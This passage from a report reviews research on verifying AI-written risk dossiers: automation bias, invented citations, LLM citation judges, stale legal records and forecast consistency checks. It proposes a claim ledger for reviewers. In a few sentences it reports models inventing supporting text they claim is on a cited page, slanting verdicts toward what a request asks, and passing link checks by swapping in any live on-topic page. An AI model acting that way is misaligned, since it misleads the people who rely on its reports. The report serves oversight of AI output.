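All of these studies measure answers to questions that already have one. The most direct evidence on forecasts is an older experiment by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, they recruited 1,152 people online and asked them to forecast six quantities for the end of December. They excluded 161 who failed an attention check or did not use the chatbot they had received, which left 991. Each person worked with one of three assistants:

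- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and give uncertainty ranges.
- The "noisy" assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident.
- The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts at all.

The researchers also asked the first two assistants for forecasts directly. The table shows how far those forecasts were from the truth, followed by the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors on that question.

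| Quantity | Super-forecasting assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone | Control users | Super-forecasting users | Noisy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals of migrants in Europe | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
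| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The noisy assistant on its own was less accurate than the superforecasting assistant on every question. But its users had 28% less error than the control group, and users of the superforecasting assistant had 24% less. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two assistants was not (p = 0.391). The researchers had predicted that the superforecasting assistant would help more.

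Bad advice can improve a forecast if the forecaster would have done worse without it. That may explain this result, because many of the participants had little idea of the answer. Before the researchers trimmed extreme values, the groups' average errors differed by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. An estimate that is 46% too high is a great help to someone who can't say whether the world has ten thousand commercial flights or ten million. Schoenegger and colleagues propose another explanation, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

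Much of the noisy assistant's success came from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the computing power of its network. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. Those with the noisy assistant made this mistake less often and gave much higher figures, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, and the difference became significant (p = 0.024). The researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

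Without the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant also did harm that doesn't show in the averages. The error of the median forecast was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one, nearly double the control group's. Wild guesses barely affect a median, so preventing them does little to improve it, and the noisy assistant's misleading advice makes it worse. This finding also depends on leaving out the Bitcoin question. With it included, the noisy group's median had the lowest error (0.41, against 0.55 for the control group). But a professional analyst who knows the subject is more like the middle of the control group than its extremes, so a misleading dossier could do more harm to their forecasts than to those of people who guess wildly.

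The participants' forecasting skill made no detectable difference to how much either assistant helped, though the researchers measured skill with only a few short questions. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone. The assistants had no web access and gave people no dossier to review, and current models are far more capable. A modern repeat would need a fourth group with no assistant, and dossiers with planted errors.

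Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced experienced forecasters on Metaculus. If the forecasters were absorbing the models' shared biases, their forecasts should have shifted in the same direction, and he found no such shift. That is mildly reassuring about skilled and motivated forecasters. But he compared existing forecasts instead of randomly giving some people access to AI, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasters had resisted the models' influence or had hardly been exposed to it.

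### Published reports with errors nobody caught

Human review can fail in practice. In 2025, the Australian government published a report on the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations, which the consulting firm Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. Both Deloitte and the department that published the report missed errors that were later found by an outside reader who knew the literature. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. The corrected version also removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

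Academic peer review has also let invented references through. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported 100 of them in papers accepted by a leading AI conference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues counted more systematically in *GhostCite*. They ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 through an automated check, then examined the suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years. One invalid reference appeared in 16 papers, presumably because authors copied it from each other.

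We can't calculate reviewers' miss rate from this evidence, because the number of errors they caught rarely becomes public. The same published count would mean a miss rate of 50% if reviewers had stopped another 604 papers with invalid citations, and 10% if they had stopped 5,436. News stories are even less informative, because they cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed in a document important enough to report on. *GhostCite* also looked only for titles that match no real work, so it would have missed every citation of a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

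### Getting reviewers to check

One approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. The simplest version asks reviewers for their own estimate first. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But in an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published in 2021, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who dislike effortful thinking benefited less, and they may be the ones who need it. Writing down an estimate before reading a dossier also shows how far the dossier moved the reviewer's estimate and which item moved it.

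Financial incentives help somewhat. In their fourth experiment, with 843 people, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The table shows the effect.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
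| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the chatbot for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and got more answers right, but they still did far worse than people who had no chatbot. In the preceding experiment, where participants heard about the payments only once, money had no significant effect on how often they declined. Analysts risk their reputations rather than 60 cents, so real stakes could have a stronger effect, but these experiments can't show how much stronger.

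Shaw and Nave both paid participants and gave them immediate feedback on each answer. Participants became much more willing to override the faulty chatbot, according to Wharton Executive Education, but Shaw and Nave report that the chatbot still reduced participants' accuracy. Risk analysts rarely get immediate feedback.

Flight-simulator experiments offer some evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias without payment. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, describes one in which people showed less of the bias when they were made responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. In another, crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, so a second reviewer may add little if both read the same dossier in the same way. Participants in that experiment did better if the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system.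 This seems to contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent the bias, but both findings can be true if a warning reduces the number of errors without eliminating them.

Li and Aral found that highlighting an AI's low-confidence passages in orange lowered people's trust in its answer. Trust also fell, though by less, when high-confidence passages were marked in green as well. Ideally, readers would trust the green passages more and the orange ones less. The experiment measured trust in the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether they did, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything may throw out good evidence along with the bad.

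Changing how a chatbot displays its sources can also leave the number people use unchanged. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four groups of people writing essays with a chatbot, with a different chatbot design for each group. People in all four groups saw about 26 citations on average and used about 5.5, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.72). The designs changed how people inserted citations, but the count doesn't show whether people chose better ones.

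Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent justification is persuasive even when the answer is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research suggesting that explanations help when they make verifying the answer easier than working it out from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Reviewers might therefore check more claims if a dossier put the exact supporting sentence beside each one instead of linking to a 90-page report, and they might be more willing to strike out a bad claim if it took only one click. No published experiment appears to have tested either change on a risk dossier.

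## Automated checks on citations, legal status and numbers

Reviewers open few of the links in a dossier, but a program can open all of them. The table lists five automated checks, roughly from simplest to hardest. A program can do the first two on its own, while the third usually needs an LLM judge, which makes mistakes too.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Error it catches | Error it passes |
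|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link resolve? | A web address or identifier | Live, dead, probably invented or unknown | An invented agency report | A real page about lead pipes |
| Does the quotation appear? | A quotation and the page | Match or no match | An invented quotation | A genuine quotation that does not support the claim |
| Does the passage support the claim? | A claim and a passage | Supported or not, with a reason | A warning about attacks cited as a report of one | A claim that matches an outdated or mistaken page |
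| Is the document current? | A document or bill number and a date | Its status on that date | A bill that expired with the last Congress | A change missing from the record |
| Can the figure be recomputed? | Counts, period and formula | A number to compare with the dossier's | A rate per decade given as a yearly rate | A wrong count or a poor reference class |

### Does the link resolve?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. When a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it didn't. The table gives percentages of each system's links.

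| System | Links | Invented | Stale | All dead links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
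| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 18.5 |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The agents' combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the simpler systems. All these percentages may be too high, because a real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never copied it.

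These systems are now out of date. In a second test, three models produced 168,021 links while answering experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare, so a model's average may be a poor guide to the rate in a particular dossier.

Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests a link and searches the archive if the page is missing. On 435 of the questions, the models could check and replace their own links before finishing. The table again gives percentages of links.

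| Model | Dead without the tool | Dead with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |

The tool removed nearly all the links it could identify as dead, but it could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unclassified links from the uncorrected answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share also holds after correction, about 2% of GPT-5.1's and Claude's links were dead but undetected, more than the tool detected.

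The correction also depends on the model. GPT-5 nano ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still not live. A program that deletes flagged links would avoid this problem. Rao and colleagues tested only whether links worked, not whether the replacements supported the claims. A model can pass that test by replacing a dead link with any live page on the subject, which makes the bad citation harder to spot.

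Some citations give only a title and authors, so a program has to search for the work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated search agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't tell works that don't exist from works its sources don't cover. Asking a model directly can be even less reliable. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models with web search whether each of 100 references was valid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best scored 56% but rejected 88% of the genuine references.

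A checker's score also depends on what counts as an invented citation. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared 20 set-ups for verifying citations, some of which flagged real papers listed under the wrong conference. Treating those flags as false alarms changed the rank of 16 set-ups and put a different one first.

### Does the quotation appear in the page?

If a model has to quote the words that support each claim, a program can search the cited page for those words. This would catch an invented quotation like the one in Deloitte's report, but a genuine quotation may still not support the claim.

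Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured both problems. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using four clinical guidelines and attached a quotation to each claim. A program checked the quotations, allowing for formatting differences and omissions marked by an ellipsis. An LLM judge then decided whether each quotation supported every detail of its claim. When a quotation left out some details of its claim, a judge also searched the rest of the text the model had read. The table gives percentages of all claims for six of the models.

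| Model | Genuine quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation did not. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the dose and purpose but not the starting time. In the water example, a genuine sentence about an intrusion might leave out whether anyone lost their supply, which the forecast depends on. An ellipsis can also hide the word "proposed" in a sentence about a bill.

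The last column shows that the missing evidence was often in text the model had already read, so an incomplete quotation is a reason to look further before rejecting the claim. Telling the models to quote support for every point improved most of their results, but a gap remained.

Careful writers also overstate their sources. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a check that blocks publication until every quantitative claim has a matching quotation and its location in the source. Five of the 15 claims in the paper's own first draft failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence.

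### Does the passage support the claim?

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this check on American court opinions and legal briefs, which often cite a particular page of an earlier case. Verma either replaced the whole case or changed only the page number, then asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. The configurations caught 93–100% of the wrong cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Citing the wrong page of the right case closely resembles the usual error in a dossier, which is citing an on-topic page that does not contain the claim.

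In one example, a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City was cited for a statement about reading claims "in context". GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence that it said was on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors Verma examined, the model's explanation described supporting text that was not there. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim that included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A text search would have caught those errors, so it makes sense to run one before asking a judge.

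Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. The table shows the results for court opinions. The last two columns show what those results would mean for a dossier in which 76.8% of citations are sound, the rate Onweller and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Chance a passed citation is sound | Chance a flagged citation is sound |
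|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 88% | 42% |
| The same, stricter prompt | 73% | 20% | 91% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 83% | 27% |
| The same, stricter prompt | 52% | 5% | 87% | 25% |

A pass from any of these judges is more informative than a working link, which raised the chance only to 77.8%. But many flagged citations are sound, so automatically deleting every flagged claim would remove good evidence. The calculation assumes that a dossier's faults are as hard to detect as Verma's wrong pages, which may not be true outside law.

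Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found that language-model judges were too strict rather than too lenient. They took a long report on 25 topics and planted errors such as wrong numbers, reversed causes and outdated information presented as current. Eight judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error, but also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that supported their claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but no judge was reliably better than the others at checking factual support.

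The type of error probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited page described an infinite one. A contradiction like this is easier to spot than a missing statement, and the wrong pages in Verma's study usually didn't contain the claim.

Some rejections happen because the judge never receives the right passage. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 errors on claims known to have support, and 91.3% came from excessive strictness or a failed search for the passage. One remedy, from *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), is to look for a better passage whenever a citation fails and check that passage before changing the citation.

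### Is the document still current?

A claim can match its source perfectly and still be wrong because a newer document has replaced the source. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice this. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced, according to the publisher's official index. Each question asked which document specified a given technology on a given date. For each replacement, the judges saw four answers:

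- The faulty answer cited the old standard after its replacement.
- One correct answer cited the new standard.
- Another cited the old standard on a date before its replacement existed.
- The last cited a different standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

The three correct answers show whether a judge is checking status or just objecting to anything old. The judges also received the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but Shah and colleagues removed any summary sentence that said the old document had been replaced. They counted an error as caught only if the judge identified the cited standard as having been replaced.

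With a correct record of the standard's status, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught with different versions of the incomplete record.

| Judge | No record, texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Marked as an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
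|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though the judges still had both texts. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but judges still missed errors they would otherwise have caught. In most of the misses, the judge approved the answer without raising any problem. Performance also dropped when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves had 12 standards in common.

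With the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 updated standards when the record listed them as in force, but 8 when the warning was added, the same number as with no record. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

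The experiment doesn't show why the judges followed the record. Trusting a record that shows no sign of being incomplete is reasonable. The judges may also have had no way to report a conflict, so Shah and colleagues added an option to report one. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other judges used it at most three times.

### Looking up a bill instead of reading about it

A bill tracker can have the same kind of gap. Suppose the House passed a bill yesterday and the tracker still lists it as in committee. A judge that sees both the tracker and a news report of the vote might still approve the dossier's outdated status. This is an inference from the experiment on technical standards, which did not test bills. Judges might do better with bills, because news reports usually mention the vote directly.

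They might also do worse on bills, because bills often change their names, while a replaced standard usually resembles its successor. For example, the June draft of the Great American AI Act led to the FRONTIER Act. In the experiment, 15 replacements had a clearly different title. Working from the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of them, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2.

A direct lookup in an official database does not need a judge. A program sends the bill's full identifier to congress.gov and compares the latest action with the status in the dossier. Shah and colleagues included an equivalent lookup as a baseline:

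| Method | Errors caught | Updated standards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a complete record | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Judges reading texts only | 31 to 46 of 48 | 6 to 9 of 48 |
| Lookup, replacements missing from the record | 0 of 24 | – |
| Judges reading texts only, same errors | 13 to 23 of 24 | – |

A lookup is better than reading only when the record is complete. For bills, the official record should determine the status up to its last update, and news reports are most useful for later changes. The lookup should return the date of that update along with the status, so the analyst knows what period it doesn't cover.

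A lookup by bill number also checks only that bill's status, so it misses text that became law as part of a larger bill. A discussion draft has no number, so the program should report "no entry found" rather than "not enacted".

### Can the figure be recomputed?

A program can check a rate only if the dossier includes the numbers used to calculate it. If the dossier lists two attacks in 8,000 utility-years and gives a rate of 0.25% a year, the program will calculate 0.025% and expose the tenfold error. It can also catch a rate per decade that the dossier labels as yearly. If the counts are missing, the analyst at least knows that the rate may be a guess.

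Recomputing a rate can't show that its inputs are right. If the record omits half the attacks, the program will reproduce the wrong rate exactly. It will also accept a rate for intrusions into office computers as the rate for interruptions to the water supply, because the arithmetic is the same. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* describes a mix-up of this kind, in which two versions of the same document attributed one headline figure to different groups in an experiment, and nobody noticed until a program compared each version with the source. The program therefore needs to check each input's label as well as its value.

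### Do the probabilities fit together?

A program can also check whether forecasts are consistent with each other, without knowing the outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) lists ten rules for this. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. An attack that interrupts water for 100,000 people can't be more probable than one that interrupts it for at least one person. The probability that the Senate passes a bill, multiplied by the probability that the bill becomes law if the Senate passes it, must equal the probability that both happen.

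They measure how badly forecasts break a rule by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, this is:

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check.

Consistent forecasts can all be wrong, because a false premise can shift them together. In the earlier bill example, four errors raised a 3% chance to 76%. An analyst using the same dossier might give the bill an 80% chance of passing the Senate and, if it passes, a 95% chance of becoming law. Those multiply to 76%, and the chance that the bill fails is 24%, so the forecasts pass every check even though the House never voted. Answering 50% to every question also passes several of the rules.

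In 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to forecast better, but making a model more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple consistency rules. However, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes inconsistency as normal when a model forecasts related events separately, so a consistency check is most useful for a dossier that combines answers from several requests.

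When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of an attack that cuts off 100,000 people and an 8% chance of an attack that cuts off anyone. Changing both to 9% removes the contradiction, but if 10% was right, it makes that forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* recommends comparing the evidence behind each forecast instead.

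### How well LLM judges agree with people

Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used scored 0.81 and 0.86 against two human annotators, who scored 0.85 against each other. Kappa was similar in other tests, at 0.79–0.88 in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classifies citation failures in answers from search-based models, and 0.82 in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports.

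Leung and colleagues found lower scores on factual support, between 0.58 and 0.70. One likely reason is that their judges had to find the evidence in a whole web page, while Zhang's judge only had to compare a claim with a short quotation. If so, putting the supporting quotation beside each claim should help automated judges as well as human reviewers.

A high average can also hide poor performance on difficult cases. Leung and colleagues used six models to help label their data, and a person decided the cases where the models disagreed. In those cases, the individual models matched the person's decision on factual support only 43–67% of the time. Some disagreements may not be the model's mistake, though. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about slight overstatement.

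Checking details with a program wherever possible reduces the damage from an LLM judge's mistakes. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), text matching settled 94.1% of the bibliographic details, such as years and journal names. An LLM judged the rest, with a kappa of only 0.67 on a sample, but correcting its labels in that sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

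### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer

A model that checks its own dossier may repeat the mistakes it made when writing it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch because their reasoning is more consistent and has fewer obvious slips. A checker that works well on a weak model's dossiers may therefore miss more errors in a strong model's.

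Changing the checker helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that are both wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge made many of the same errors when grading against a rubric.

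*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked deep research reports, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average. This overlap measures how often models err on the same item, so it is compatible with the finding that two models often agree when both are wrong. Overlap is the more relevant measure for a yes-or-no check on a citation.

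Suppose two judges each miss 40% of unsupported citations and flag 13% of sound ones, roughly the rates for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. If their errors are independent and the analyst investigates every citation that either one flags, the two together miss 16% of unsupported citations but flag 24% of sound ones. If the judges make identical errors, adding the second changes neither rate.

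## A checking procedure for a dossier before it is used

Automated checks can cover a whole dossier with little effort, but they miss many citations that are on topic but don't support the claim. A person could catch more of these, but rarely has time to read every source. In the procedure below, the reviewer therefore spends most of their effort on the few claims that determine the estimate.

In the table, "partly tested" means that experiments support part of the step, or support the whole step on a related task. "Only reasonable" means that only argument supports the step. No step counts as fully tested, because no published experiment appears to have applied any of the steps to risk dossiers and scored the resulting forecasts.

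| Step | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reviewer records an estimate before opening the dossier | Partly tested | It reduces over-reliance on AI in other tasks |
| 2. The request leaves out the requester's view | Partly tested | Stated views shift models' answers, but the effect on forecast accuracy is unknown |
| 3. The model runs a second search for contrary evidence | Only reasonable | No direct test |
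| 4. Every claim goes into a ledger | Partly tested | A similar ledger improved forecasts for half the models in one test |
| 5. The reviewer reads legal status from the official record on the day of use | Partly tested | Lookups worked on internet standards, if the record was complete |
| 6. Every base rate shows its counts | Only reasonable | Counts allow a check, but nobody has measured the benefit |
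| 7. A second person rechecks the claims that matter most | Partly tested | Experts did well at settling disputed claims, but the choice of claims is untested |
| 8. The reviewer recomputes the estimate without the claims that failed | Partly tested | Weighing items separately helped models, but dropping failed claims is untested |

### Before the reviewer opens the dossier

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", a measure of how far a dossier moves a reviewer who wrote down an estimate before reading it. If the reviewer starts at 10%, the dossier implies 31% and the reviewer settles on 24%, the weight is (24 − 10)/(31 − 10), or 0.67. A high weight is fine if the dossier is sound, but the higher the weight, the more the final estimate depends on the dossier being sound.

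Setting a base rate first also helped models. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took the base rate from historical data or from a model that was shown no evidence. The model then judged each piece of evidence separately, and a program combined the results with Bayes' rule. On 60 test tasks, this gave a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.269 when the model read everything at once. Without the base rate, the score worsened to 0.281. Some of the tasks were research questions rewritten as multiple choice, so the gain on real risk forecasts could differ.

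It also makes sense to decide in advance what will count as support. In *HydroMind* (2026), an agent studied four questions about modelling water flows. When it had to write down acceptance criteria before seeing the final results, the share of its claims that failed a recheck fell from 20% to 5%. The study had only 84 claims across three set-ups, so the difference comes from a few claims.

Leaving the requester's view out of the request probably does little harm. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no measurable gain from giving models the average human forecast. Newer models may make better use of one, but the analyst can always add a crowd forecast or market price after the search.

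The second search should return only sources and passages, and the reviewer should draw the conclusion. A model that also gives a verdict may slant it toward what the request asks for, as Claude Code did in the immigration study. *Hindcast* (2026), a system for testing forecasts on past prediction markets, asks for evidence for and against each option. Its forecasting prompt allows the model to move confidently away from the prior only if the evidence is clearly stronger on one side.

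### The claim ledger

A ledger gives each claim its own entry, so the reviewer can see what it rests on and what it does to the estimate. Here is an invented entry for the water question:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Intruders have reached the control systems of several utilities |
| Source | Federal security advisory, page 4 |
| Exact passage | "Intruders could reach control systems through remote-access software" |
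| Date of source | 3 March 2026 |
| Date checked | 5 December 2026 |
| Effect on the estimate | Likelihood ratio of 4 |
| Shared origin | A newspaper article in the dossier repeats this advisory |
| Status | Failed: the passage warns of access but does not report any |

With the claim and the passage side by side, the reviewer can spot the error without opening the advisory. A program still has to confirm that the passage is genuine.

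*Forecast-Dojo*, from September 2026, offers a working precedent. It replays 230 past prediction-market events, and models forecast each one at several dates using only the news available by then. In one setting, a model carries forward a notebook from each date to the next, with its current probabilities and a ledger of evidence. Each entry records a claim, the outcomes it makes more or less likely, the date of the evidence, a note on the source and whether the claim is still active.

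The model may not delete an entry. If newer evidence overrides a claim, the model marks the old entry "superseded" and adds a new one. In the prompt's example, the model does this to a single blog's rumour of imminent approval when a regulator opens a formal review. The same rule would also work for a bill that moves from committee to the floor, because the reviewer could see both the current stage and the outdated report. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, uses the same ledger format.

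The notebook improved Brier scores for only 6 of the 12 models, though it cut research costs by a median of 24% for the five models with published prices. The experiment tested the notebook as a memory aid, so it doesn't show whether a ledger helps people find errors. The models also wrote their own entries, including the dates, and some entries could be wrong. A risk dossier also needs fields for the exact passage and the likelihood ratio.

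Numbers need more detail in the ledger than other claims do. *REPORT-OPS* (2026), a system that writes reports on supercomputer operations, keeps each number with its unit, definition, period and source. It labels claims as supported, qualified, contradicted or unsupported, and removes the unsupported ones. For a base rate, the ledger should also record the number of events and the number of cases.

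"Not yet verified" should be a separate status from "failed". When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace numbers to an agent's files, a strict program could certify only about half of the traceable ones. When a language model judged one of the remaining numbers traceable, it was right 80% of the time. The researchers recommend letting the program certify what it can, using the model to sort the rest, and leaving the final decision to a person.

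### Why random spot checks are weak

A reviewer short of time might pick a few claims at random. Suppose a dossier has 60 claims, 6 of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 10 and recognizes every error. The probability of missing all six is the number of ways to choose 10 claims from the 54 sound ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 10 from all 60:

C(54, 10)/C(60, 10) = 0.32

The reviewer therefore has a 68% chance of finding at least one error, so a random check can show that a dossier is unreliable. But it does little to correct the dossier, because on average the reviewer finds only 10 × 6/60 = 1 of the six errors and the other five remain.

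A random check that finds no errors is also weak evidence that the dossier has none. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate that if a reviewer initially thought the dossier was equally likely to have no errors or six, ten clean checks should raise the probability of no errors from 50% to 76%. If the alternative was a single error, they should raise it only to 55%.

Longer dossiers take more checking, even if all the extra claims are true. If, as before, a dossier is equally likely to contain two errors or none, a reviewer who wants to be 80% sure it has none has to check 5 claims in a 10-claim dossier and 40 in an 80-claim one, and find no errors. Asking for a shorter dossier may therefore do as much good as checking more of a long one.

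Bańka and Chudziak assume that the reviewer never misjudges a claim and that all claims matter equally. Real reviewers miss errors, which makes a clean result even less informative. In a risk dossier, a few claims usually matter far more than the rest, so it is better for the reviewer to choose which claims to check by their importance.

### Checking the claims that move the estimate

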